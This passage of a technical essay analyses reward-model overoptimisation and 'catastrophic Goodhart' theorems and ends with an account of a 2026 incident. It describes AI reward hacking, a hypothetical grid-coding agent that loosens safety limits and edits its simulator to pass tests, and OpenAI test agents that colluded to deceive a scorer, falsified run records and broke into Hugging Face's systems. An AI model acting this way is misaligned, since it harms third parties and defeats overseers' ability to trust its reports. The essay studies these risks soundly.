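For large N, this is about 1 nat less than the divergence from keeping only the top 1/N. The table's last column gives the expected value of the highest of N draws from a normal distribution, in standard deviations above the mean.

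| N | Bits | KL divergence (nats) | Highest of N normal draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| 8,192 | 13 | 8.0 | 3.8 |
| 60,000 | 15.9 | 10.0 | 4.3 |
| 4.2 million | 22 | 14.2 | 5.1 |

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested up to N = 60,000 responses per prompt in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested up to 8,192 in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Each further bit doubles the number of responses, so 30 bits would take about a billion responses per prompt.

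Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because it changes the model instead of sampling from a fixed one. Conditioning with a divergence of 50 nats would keep 1 outcome in 5 × 10²¹, but a trained policy can reach 50 nats without anyone drawing that many samples. Reaching that divergence doesn't make the policy as selective as the conditioning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs much more divergence than best-of-N for the same amount of optimisation, and they note that a policy can change in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the true reward. They therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare methods.

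### How fast the gain disappears

If V is bounded and the independent error X has a smooth power-law tail, with P(X ≥ x) proportional to x^(−k), then the gain at a high threshold t is roughly proportional to 1/t. The share of outcomes that pass is roughly proportional to t^(−k). Cutting the remaining gain to a tenth therefore takes a threshold 10 times as high, which reduces the share that passes by a factor of 10^k.

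With k = 2, the gain in the two-valued example is 0.20 when 1 outcome in 97 passes and 0.02 when 1 in 10,000 does. With k = 5, each tenfold reduction in the gain requires selection 100,000 times as strict, or 16.6 more bits, which is more than the whole range of the 60,000-draw experiment. A developer who used best-of-N with such an error could see the average fall from its peak but would never see it approach the baseline.

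### A rule of thumb based on correlation

*On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment* suggests a limit on how strict selection should be. If the proxy and true utility have a correlation of ρ before selection, it can be counterproductive to select a smaller share than

√(ρ⁻² − 1).

When the error is independent, this is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of true utility. By this formula, if the proxy's correlation with true utility is 0.9, it is unsafe to select less than the top 48% (the paper prints 49%). At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995. If this were true in general, nearly every competitive grant programme would be far too selective.

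The rule comes from a theorem about a true utility that is uniform between 0 and 1 and an error that follows a power law. El-Mhamdi and Hoang set the threshold at the value a perfect outcome has when its error is the smallest possible. They show that the correlation among the selected outcomes is already negative there if the error is small, and that the share of outcomes selected is proportional to the ratio in the formula. The rule leaves out the constant of proportionality, which matters a lot. For a density that falls as x^(−3.5), the theorem's printed constant is 2.2, but its proof gives 0.45. The correct value is about 0.13, because the proof treats the standard deviation of the true utility as 1 when it is 0.29.

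In the earlier power-law example with a smallest error of 0.1, the correlation before selection is 0.89, so following the rule would mean selecting at least the top 52%.

| Share selected | Average true utility |
|---|---|
| All | 0.50 |
| 52% | 0.73 |
| 11% | 0.90 |
| 1 in 210 | 0.71 |
| 1 in 730 | 0.64 |
| 1 in 110,000 | 0.52 |

The peak is at about 11%. A foundation that followed the rule would give up more than 40% of the available gain. A foundation could select 1 proposal in 210 and still do about as well as the rule allows.

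In another of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, the rule is wrong by a much larger factor. True utility and error both follow power laws, with tails that shrink as x^(−6) and x^(−2.5) respectively. Harm begins only when selection reaches about 1 in 4 million (2²²). Very good outcomes are not especially rare under a power law, so high scores at first usually come from high true utility. Error becomes the more likely cause only at much higher scores, where its heavier tail matters more.

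The example is meant to have an error whose standard deviation is 1/256 that of true utility, but the published formula for the error's scale has a fraction upside down. As printed, the formula gives a ratio of about 1/7, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.99. Average V then peaks when selection reaches about 1 in 1.2 million, fairly close to the published figure, whereas under the rule, selection would have stopped at 14%. With the intended ratio, the peak would be at about 1 in 7 trillion.

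If true utility and the error are independent and both normal, average V has no peak, whatever the correlation between the proxy and true utility. That correlation mostly reflects how the proxy behaves on ordinary outcomes, so we can't use it to locate a peak that depends on rare ones. The rule is best read as a warning that decline can begin early when the error has a heavy tail and true utility is bounded.

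### The log-normal case

El-Mhamdi and Hoang plotted a case in which true utility V is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is log-normal (its logarithm is normal) with a standard deviation of 0.25. Average V rises for a second time in their plot, but the zero-gain theorem covers this case, so average V must eventually return to 0.5. The finite plot alone could mislead a reader into concluding that optimising even harder escapes Goodhart's law.

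The second rise is probably not real. Whether stricter selection helps depends on the error's hazard rate, which is the chance, per unit of x, that an error of at least x is very close to x. Good outcomes need slightly smaller errors to pass the threshold, which is a large advantage where the hazard rate is high. Average V rises with the threshold if the hazard rate increases over the whole range of errors that outcomes need to pass, and falls if it decreases over that range. The hazard rate keeps increasing for a normal error, keeps decreasing for a Pareto error, and is constant for an exponential error.

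The hazard rate of a log-normal error rises to a single peak, at an error of about 2.44 in this example, and then keeps falling. The minimum error an outcome needs to pass a threshold t is between t − 1 and t. When t is above 3.44, that whole range is past the peak, so raising t further can only lower the average V of the outcomes that pass. About 1 outcome in 70,000 passes a threshold of 3.44.

| Threshold | Share that passes | Average true utility |
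|---|---|---|
| None | All | 0.50 |
| 2 | 11% | 0.81 |
| 3.25 | 1 in 19,000 | 0.855 |
| 10 | 1 in 2 × 10²⁰ | 0.78 |
| 145 | 1 in 10⁹⁵ | 0.55 |

Rounding would explain the second rise. To find the probability of a very large error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang subtracted a number extremely close to ½ from ½. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds the difference to zero when it is below about 10⁻¹⁶. As the threshold rises, the worst outcomes reach this limit first, because they need the largest errors. The program then gives them a weight of zero, and average V appears to climb towards 1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang warned about approximation errors and repeated the calculation with 10,000 evenly spaced values of V, but that check would have the same problem if it used the same subtraction.

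The limit is no better a guide to practice than the plot. Average V falls only from 0.855 to 0.78 as selection tightens from 1 in 19,000 to 1 in 2 × 10²⁰. It is certain to return to 0.5, but at levels of selection that nobody could reach by sampling.

### Finite sets of texts

A language model with a limited context has a highest possible reward, so its rewards can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Infinitely strict selection then means choosing the text with the highest reward. That text's true utility may be anywhere in the range of V, whatever the theorems about heavy tails imply.

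Suppose that in the two-valued example with the 1/x² tail, no error can exceed 1,000. At a threshold of 100, average V is still 0.02, and at 900 it is 0.01. But at a threshold of 1,000, which only 1 outcome in a billion passes, a bad outcome would need an error of 1,001. That is impossible, so every outcome that passes is good and average V is 1. The zero-gain limit is therefore false in this example, but it still correctly describes the result of selecting 1 outcome in 10,000 or 1 in a million.

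Kwa and colleagues instead use the looser notion of an "effectively" heavy-tailed reward, which avoids this problem but changes the kind of claim. How large the rewards must be depends on how hard someone optimises, so the claim is no longer about a limit. Applying it requires knowing how the error behaves at roughly the level of selection the optimiser will reach.

### Measured tails of reward models

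The 16,000 short texts whose scores looked normal were part of a larger test by Kwa and colleagues. Llama 7B-chat generated those texts, and the reward model Starling 7B-alpha scored them. Kwa and colleagues also used Starling and a smaller reward model, based on Pythia 1.4B, to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens.

The small model's scores for random tokens also looked approximately normal, but Starling's were harder to classify. Their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, and one outlier could indicate a heavy tail in the strict sense. The Hill estimator, which uses the largest values in a sample to estimate 1/k for a power law, was around 0.20 at the higher values but fluctuated. A stable value of 0.20 would indicate a power law with k = 5. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the generated texts because a chat model is a more realistic starting point than random tokens.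 They conclude that the rewards are consistent with light tails.

Random samples of this size cover only about 14 or 15 bits of selection. Suppose 1 text in 100,000 triggers a fault that gives it an enormous score. A sample of 16,000 texts then has an 85% chance of containing no such text, in which case the scores would look normal. Best-of-N with N = 1 million would nearly always choose a text that triggers the fault.

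This is why Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring sequences directly. They changed tokens step by step to increase the reward, using a method others had developed for attacking the safeguards of chat models. Producing the best sequence 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only 0.026 and use 13.35 nats. (The printed sum, 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), equals 0.019. The stated result of 0.0257 is correct if ordinary texts averaged −0.3329.) With the same 13.35 nats, conditioning could select the top 1 in 630,000 texts, whose rewards would average nearly 5 standard deviations above the mean if rewards are normally distributed.

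The search found no sign of the extreme rewards that the rare-outcome policy requires, but it ran for only 1,000 iterations on one reward model. Kwa and colleagues also measured only the reward U, not the error X. They regard a light-tailed reward as strong evidence of a light-tailed error, but it gives no evidence about whether the error is independent of true utility.

### Measured peaks and the baseline

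Measuring how optimisation affects true utility requires a way to observe V. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a "gold standard" in place of human judgement. It labelled pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score. They shifted all scores so that the initial model averages zero, so a negative gold score would mean a loss relative to that baseline.

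The gold score first rose and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the curves that fitted best were

R = d · (a − b·d) for best-of-N,

R = d · (a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are positive constants that differ between the two methods. With larger proxy models, b was smaller and the decline was weaker. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve from data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it at N = 60,000, so it did make a real prediction.

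The summary of the result as a rise and then a decline leaves open whether the score ends above or below zero. In the formulas, where d is the square root of the KL divergence, the best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and crosses zero at d = a/b, which is 4 times the KL divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning, the curve crosses zero at e², or about 7.4, times the KL divergence of the peak. A best-of-N curve that peaks at N = 1,000 would not cross zero until N is about 50 billion. To cross zero by N = 60,000, it would have to peak at about N = 32 or lower. The score in such an experiment can therefore decline and still end well above the baseline.

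Beyond the crossing, both curves fall without limit, and Gao and colleagues say the term with b leads to an unbounded loss of utility in the limit. The loss in their experiment must be bounded, because the gold model can score only finitely many texts and so its score has a minimum. Gao and colleagues also note that the curve for reinforcement learning probably fails near the start, where its slope would be infinite. The formulas summarise the range in between well, but that fit doesn't justify extending them to infinity and treating an ordinary decline as an infinite loss.

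*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the formula used for reinforcement learning to some methods that train directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. Instead of a gold score, it uses a win rate, which is how often GPT-4 prefers the model's answers to human-written ones. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic fit. A win rate can't fall below 0%, so the formula must fail here too under strong enough optimisation.

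Gao and colleagues also estimate what happens if developers collect fresh feedback and retrain the reward model during reinforcement learning. If they do this k times at equal distances, and if a and b stay the same, the score becomes

R = d · (a − b·ln d + b·ln k).

The peak then occurs at k times the distance and is k times as high. Gao and colleagues don't expect this to hold for arbitrarily large k, but it shows that the peak's location depends partly on how developers train the model. A theorem about one fixed proxy doesn't account for this dependence.

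Aouad and colleagues studied how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt. They measured every gain relative to the average at N = 1.

The peak gain was roughly a constant plus a multiple of the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation and one using a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the two fit almost equally well. Both fit far better than a formula in which the gain is proportional to the amount of data. Under either formula, more data raises the peak slowly. Multiplying the number of comparisons by 500 multiplies the square root of the logarithm by only 1.4.

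These gains are measured at the best N for each proxy, so we can't tell from the scaling law whether a score would fall below the baseline at a larger N.

The theoretical part of the same paper includes a proxy that can be optimised without true reward peaking and then falling. Aouad and colleagues define this proxy as each response's expected true reward, given all the comparison data. For any policy that relies only on these data, average true reward then equals average proxy reward, so raising one always raises the other. A foundation could approximate this by correcting its reviewer's scores. If extremely high scores usually come from large errors, the corrected value of such a score is close to the baseline, and the foundation would prefer proposals with moderately high scores. The correction requires knowledge of how errors behave at extreme scores, which small samples don't provide.

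*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes the usual failure in large models as milder than a collapse, with the model learning to look good to the evaluator without doing what people wanted. This fits a decline from a peak, but it is a general description, not a measurement against a baseline.

Losses below the baseline do occur in experiments, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' RLHF run without a penalty. This result is consistent with the best-of-N measurements, because best-of-N can only choose among responses that the base model wrote, while reinforcement learning can make a model produce text that the base model would almost never write.

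## When zero gain or a loss amounts to a real disaster

A gain of zero can be harmless or ruinous, depending on what the baseline is worth in the world. Let S be the true utility if nobody runs the system at all. Then

E_opt[V] − S = gain + (E[V] − S),

where E_opt[V] is the average true utility after optimisation and E[V] is the baseline. In the zero-gain limit, the first term on the right vanishes, and an independent error keeps it from being negative. Neither result restricts the second term, which compares the baseline with a world that doesn't contain the system.

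### Three baselines for the same limit

Suppose the base distribution is the text that an untuned language model writes. If reward training left the model no better than this baseline, the developer would have a failed product. Kwa mentioned this case when he defended the name "catastrophic Goodhart", arguing that a model no more aligned than its base model is a bad outcome for a company like OpenAI. Other people lose little, since they can decline to use a bad chatbot.

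If the base distribution describes the world as it is, E[V] equals S, and the only loss in the zero-gain limit is the effort spent optimising.

Kwa also described a baseline at which the same limit would be a disaster. A superintelligent model might be able to bring about almost anything, so he suggested thinking of its prior as "irreversibly putting the world in a random state". The base distribution then consists of plans that succeed but don't aim at anything people want. Very few of the resulting states would suit human beings, so E[V] is far below S, and a gain of zero leaves the world at that level.

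The objection to this argument is that a random policy is incompetent. An agent that acts at random rarely accomplishes anything, so it does little harm. Kwa thought that the reader who disliked the name was imagining this kind of agent.

Both pictures can be true of the same system. Suppose it can carry out a million different sequences of actions. Of these, 999,000 leave the world as it is, with a utility of 0.9. The other 1,000 each lead to a different outcome, of which 990 are ruinous (utility 0) and 10 are as good as possible (utility 1). Picking a sequence at random gives an average utility of 0.899. Picking one of the 1,001 possible outcomes at random, then taking actions that produce it, gives an average of 0.011. Both procedures are random, but the first causes ruin about once in 1,000 times and the second about 99% of the time.

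In RLHF, the base distribution is instead the output of a pre-trained model that imitates human text. To apply Kwa's argument there, one would have to show that this model, given the power to act, would wreck the world before any reward training. The disaster would then come from deploying the base model, not from Goodhart's law.

### Contemporary and primordial value

Marklund and colleagues use a single model for both the incompetent agent and the competent but misdirected one. The designer's true reward V lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on the outcome. The researchers call such objectives consequentialist, in contrast to objectives that judge the actions themselves, such as imitating people. The agent knows how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward U.

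The contemporary value, C, is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the true reward. The primordial value, Q, is the best expected true reward from an agent that knows the environment but maximises a reward function containing no such information. In the example with a million sequences, if nobody can tell in advance which sequence does what, C is 0.899 and Q is 0.011.

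Marklund and colleagues illustrate the difference with a humanoid robot. If a randomly initialised neural network controls its joints, the robot falls over and lies there. If the robot is superintelligent and the network instead defines its goal, the robot does everything it can to produce whatever the network scores highly, and the result may look nothing like the present world.

Under this definition, performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold T, which can be anywhere from Q + σ/2 to C, where σ is the standard deviation of true reward when the agent maximises the best uninformed reward function. In the example, σ is about 0.10, so T can be anything from 0.063 to 0.899. A slight worsening of the world counts as a catastrophe if T is at the top of this range, but only almost complete ruin does if T is at the bottom. The definition therefore doesn't fix how large a loss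 must be to count as catastrophic. An agent could do much worse than Q, for example by maximising −V.

The paper's more realistic example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. The contemporary value is the value of the grid under its present human managers. An agent acting at random would hardly threaten that value, since even getting a code change accepted takes some skill. In the example, a very capable agent instead maximises a proxy that rewards fewer outages and code that passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce shutdowns and changes the simulator so that the code still passes. This improves the proxy but increases the risk of a severe blackout.

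The designer could rule out this trick once someone had noticed it. Marklund and colleagues argue that the real difficulty is that there are too many possible tricks to list and exclude in advance. Their main theorem expresses this difficulty as an amount of information.

### How much information a safe objective needs

Theorem 1 gives a minimum for the information about V that the proxy must contain if the agent is to achieve an expected true reward of at least T. Writing q for Q + σ/2, the minimum in bits is

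(1/a) · [T · log₂(T/q) + (1 − T) · log₂((1 − T)/(1 − q))].

The number a measures how attainable outcomes are. In each possible environment, an agent that knew the environment could bring about a given outcome with some maximum probability. Averaging this maximum over the possible environments gives one value for each outcome, and a is the largest of these values.

The theorem has three main conditions:

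- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, so knowing the value of one outcome gives no clue to the value of another.
- The true reward is independent of the set of results that the agent can attain.
- The designer fixes the proxy without knowing the environment, so the proxy carries no information about it beyond what the true reward itself carries.

A simple case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, with a true reward of 1, and the rest are unsafe, with a true reward of 0. Each outcome has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being attainable. We can then sort the outcomes at random into 1,000 groups, exactly one of which will turn out to be attainable. The agent will pick the outcome with the highest proxy reward in that group.

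Because the designer doesn't know which group it will be, the proxy has to put a safe outcome at the top of about half the groups to reach an average true reward of 0.5. If the proxy contained no information, the top outcome would be safe in only 1% of them. Raising the share from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.3 bits per group, or about 2,300 bits in all. Marklund and colleagues compare this to a contingency plan, because naming one safe outcome achieves little if the agent can't reach it, so the proxy must also rank the alternatives correctly.

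The table gives the minimum number of bits for T = 0.5.

| q | a = 1 | a = 1 in 1,000 | a = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 740 | 740,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.3 | 2,300 | 2.3 million |
| 0.000001 | 9.0 | 9,000 | 9.0 million |

Attainability matters far more here than the rarity of safe outcomes. But even 9 million bits is only about a megabyte, which is hardly prohibitive. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues estimate millions or billions of terabytes, because fully describing one outcome might take terabytes and the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

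That estimate seems to confuse the information needed to find some safe outcome with the length of that outcome's description. The expression in square brackets grows with the first, not the second. If one outcome in 100 is safe, it takes 6.6 bits to point to a safe one, however long the full description is. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so for the estimate to hold, only one outcome in 2 to the power of 8 trillion could be safe. This might be true if the outcomes include every possible string of computer logs, since nearly all such strings are gibberish. But a working energy grid can't generate most of those strings. The theorem assumes that rewards are independent of what the agent can attain, which makes safe outcomes just as rare among attainable outcomes as among all conceivable ones.

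The amount of information in real proxies is also uncertain. A choice between two responses conveys at most one bit, so 300,000 human comparisons convey at most 300,000 bits, which is less than several entries in the table. But reward models usually start from a pre-trained language model, whose training text also carries information about what people want.

### Which assumption does the work

Theorem 1 implies that an agent whose proxy contains too little information can't reach the threshold. If the proxy contains no information, the agent does no better than Q by definition. The result therefore resembles the zero-gain limit, with Q in place of the baseline. This outcome is catastrophic only because the contemporary value is much higher than the primordial value.

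Marklund and colleagues assume this gap without deriving it, stipulating in their simple case that a policy is more likely to be safe than an outcome is. If both probabilities were 1%, an agent with an uninformed proxy would do exactly as well as a random policy. The information bound would still hold for any target above 1%, but missing that target would not make the world worse than before deployment.

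Their simple case also matches policies with attainable outcomes one to one. The share of policies that are safe can still differ from the share of attainable outcomes that are safe, but only because both sets are infinite. If both sets were finite, one-to-one matching would make the two shares equal. With finite sets, a gap requires many policies to lead to the same few safe outcomes, as in the example where 999,000 sequences leave the world unchanged.

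That example also suggests how purely random mistakes could produce a harmful dependence between error and utility. Suppose the proxy adds an independent random error to the true utility of each of the 1,001 outcomes, and the errors are large compared with the differences in utility. All 999,000 harmless sequences lead to one outcome, so they share a single error. The ruinous outcomes have 990 separate errors, so the largest error nearly always belongs to one of them. Across the base distribution of action sequences, the error of any such proxy depends on V, even though the errors were drawn independently of V. Unlimited optimisation lowers average utility from 0.899 to about 0.011.

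The premise behind the gap is therefore that bad outcomes are far more varied than good ones, but most uninformed behaviour keeps the world in a good one. This is plausible for a robot or a coding agent in a world that already functions. It would be false for a patient who will die without treatment, because doing nothing is then among the worst policies and contemporary value is low.

The condition that rewards are independent across outcomes is unrealistic, and Marklund and colleagues relax it in Theorem 2. Outcomes now form clusters. All outcomes in a cluster have the same true reward, and rewards are independent between clusters. The bound keeps its form, except that a now measures how attainable a cluster is. They argue that this needn't help much, because similar outcomes are probably about equally attainable. In the extreme case, either all the outcomes in a cluster are attainable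 or none are, and a stays the same.

Clustering helps a great deal if outcomes are instead attainable independently of one another. If a cluster contains 1,000 outcomes, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being attainable, there is a 63% chance that at least one is. In a deterministic environment, this lowers the factor 1/a from 1,000 to about 1.6.

In one cluster of outcomes, the world goes on much as before. A capable agent can nearly always stay in that cluster by doing nothing, so the value of a is close to 1 and the theorem requires only the few bits in the first column of the table. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a short description of a safe objective that rewards leaving things alone. Such a description may still be hard to write, because the agent might take extreme measures to keep the world "unchanged" in whatever sense the proxy captures. The theorem doesn't measure that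 difficulty. An agent with this objective would also be of little use.

Most of the information is needed only because the designer must fix the proxy in advance. In the case with 1,000 groups, a designer who learned which group was attainable would need 2.3 bits instead of 2,300. The agent could also propose attainable outcomes at random and let the designer accept or reject them. If 1% of outcomes were safe, finding a safe one would take about 100 proposals on average. This works only if the designer can recognise a safe outcome from its description, which a manipulative agent might prevent. Marklund and colleagues recommend research on agents that keep learning what people want while acting.

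Another gap is that the theorem is about an agent that maximises its objective perfectly, although they state that their results apply to any objective that modern industrial training produces. They acknowledge that developers usually stop training early and then deploy a fixed model that doesn't explicitly maximise anything. The model might behave as if it did, but they leave the conditions for this to later research.

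### Why limited optimisation can help

Theorem 3, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent that optimises only a little. The agent starts from an even mix of the best uninformed policies and maximises the proxy under a KL penalty of strength 1/λ, so a larger λ means stronger optimisation. For any positive amount of information, there is a proxy containing no more than that amount and a λ at which the agent does better than C. This requires only that some of the starting policies can turn out better than others.

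The proof uses the proxy U = ηV + noise, where η is a small positive number and the noise is normal and independent of V. When λ is close to zero, each small increase in λ raises expected true reward by η times the average variance of V among the starting policies. Since the variance is positive, so is the initial gain.

The theorem guarantees that a gain exists but not that it is large. In the example with a million sequences, the variance of V is about 0.0008. With η = 0.1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, average utility peaks when λ is about 0.05, with a gain of roughly 0.000002. As λ grows without limit, average utility falls from 0.899 to about 0.015. The abstract describes the outcomes of suitably constrained agents as valuable, which is more than the theorem proves.

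### Disaster in law and in philosophy

Lawmakers and philosophers define "catastrophic" without mentioning a proxy. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) regulates the developers of the most advanced AI models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

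The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes, among other things, risks from information that is publicly available from other sources.

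This threshold refers to absolute harm, so a model can cross it while raising expected utility, or lower expected utility without crossing it. A medical model that killed 60 people in one incident while evading its developer's control would cross the threshold even if it had prevented 1,000 deaths that year. A model that cost each of 200 million people $10 in separate incidents would not cross it, despite doing $2 billion of damage. The law also doesn't require the damage to be permanent. A billion dollars of property damage counts even if insurers pay for all of it and builders replace the property within a year.

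Permanence is central to the philosophical idea of an existential catastrophe. In 2013, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or a drastic and permanent loss of what that life could achieve. A pandemic that killed 100 million people would far exceed California's threshold, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if civilisation recovered.

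Bostrom's definition compares the outcome with what could have been. Suppose the world has a utility of 0.5 today and would in time have reached 1, but an optimiser locks it at 0.5 forever. The gain relative to today is zero, but the loss of the better future may be an existential catastrophe, even if nobody dies as a direct result.

| Definition of a disaster | Compared with | Size of the loss | Permanent? |
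|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-gain limit, as Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic" | The base distribution | None | Not required |
| Marklund and colleagues | A threshold no higher than contemporary value | Any fall below the threshold | Not required |
| California Legislature | No comparison; absolute harm in a single incident | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property | Not required |
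| Bostrom | What intelligent life could have achieved | Extinction or a drastic loss of potential | Required |

### From a theorem to a disaster

An argument that starts from one of the theorems and ends with a disaster therefore needs further premises about the world:

- **The base distribution.** The argument must identify what the optimiser starts from, such as a model's ordinary outputs, random actions or random but achievable outcomes.
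- **The value of the baseline.** It must compare the baseline with what would happen if nobody used the system. If the baseline is already terrible, zero gain is enough for a disaster. If it is good, the argument needs a large loss below it.
- **The dependence of error on utility.** If the argument relies on a loss from selection, it must give a reason why the proxy would overrate bad outcomes, such as an omitted goal or a much greater variety of bad outcomes.
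- **The amount of optimisation.** A real system must optimise hard enough to reach the harmful range.
- **Reversibility.** Somebody must fail to notice the harm in time, or be unable to undo it.

The premises can partly replace one another. An unlimited loss in the limit is no threat if operators reliably stop the system near the peak, but modest optimisation can cause a disaster if one bad action is irreversible. In the energy-grid example, the dependence comes from the omitted goal of safety, and the high baseline comes from a working grid. The remaining questions are whether engineers would notice the loosened limits before a blackout, and how long it would take to restore power.

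### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research wrote it after six days at OpenAI's premises. They relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read the records, and OpenAI could redact non-public information.

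OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof. By mistake, the benchmark included some impossible tasks, in which the specified weakness didn't allow a break-in.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many worked together on ways to deceive the automated scorer. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, and METR found that agents did so despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, whereas an earlier report by Fortune (2026) described them as looking for the benchmark's answers in Hugging Face's datasets.

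In the theorems' terms, the proxy U is the benchmark score, and the true utility V includes an honest measurement of hacking skill and the security of other people's computers. The best-known theorem about catastrophic Goodhart explains almost nothing here because it requires a heavy-tailed error, and a pass-or-fail score has no heavy tail.

The results about dependence fit better. No honest attempt can pass an impossible task, so selecting runs that pass selects only runs that cheat, however rare cheating was at first. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually the ones with impossible tasks. To explain why the cheating extended to another company's systems, we also need the fact that Hugging Face's security had no weight in the score, which makes it an omitted goal in the sense of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell.

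But in their theorem every omitted attribute falls to its minimum. That would overstate the harm here, because destroying Hugging Face's data would not have helped any agent pass. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's analysis of the incident, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved rather cautiously.

In all of the theorems, the optimiser responds to the actual value of U, whereas the agents optimised what they believed the proxy to be. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flags. They held back because they believed that the scorer would read the record of each run and reject any flag obtained in an unintended way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented this check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had. The attack grew out of their efforts to get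 round the check.

We also can't use the theorems to work out how much optimisation took place. The number of agents and messages suggests the scale, but it can't be converted into a threshold or a KL divergence. The agents searched for plans and shared discoveries during their runs, which differs from selecting among independent draws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a highly capable internal research model running with reduced safeguards. This agrees with Marklund and colleagues' claim that danger comes from competence, since random actions would be very unlikely to have breached another company's servers. It doesn't test their theorem, which is about the information in a proxy.

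The baseline is easier to identify. If OpenAI had not run the evaluation, these agents would not have entered Hugging Face's systems, so Hugging Face suffered a loss relative to that baseline. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets, and was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents also reached other organisations' environments, including one belonging to a customer of the cloud provider Modal Labs.

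Much of the harm was reversible. IT Brief Australia reported that Hugging Face had removed the intruder's foothold, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced credentials. A company can't undo the disclosure of data, however, and Dubach cautions on his personal site that the lack of bulk extraction in the logs investigators reviewed doesn't prove that nothing left the system. Detection was also slow at OpenAI. Its technical report dates the compromise to July 11–13, the detection of suspicious internal activity to July 19 and the first containment measures to July 20, so an agent with a more destructive aim would have had about a week before containment began.

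None of these accounts reports deaths, injuries or damage near $1 billion, so the harm they describe falls well short of the amounts in California's definition. The behaviour does resemble two kinds that the law lists: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and the evasion of a developer's control. The law also has a category called the critical safety incident, which can include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, even when nobody is hurt. Such deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents researched ways to falsify their own records, and METR found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the records it evaluated. Even if that meets the legal test, it would not make the incident itself a catastrophe.

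Under the definition by Marklund and colleagues, whether this loss is catastrophic depends on the threshold, T. If T equals contemporary value, any expected loss is catastrophic. If T is far enough below that, this loss would not qualify. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot" and suggests that it might be the last. That prediction depends on whether future systems will have access to something that people can't rebuild or replace, and whether anyone will stop them sooner.
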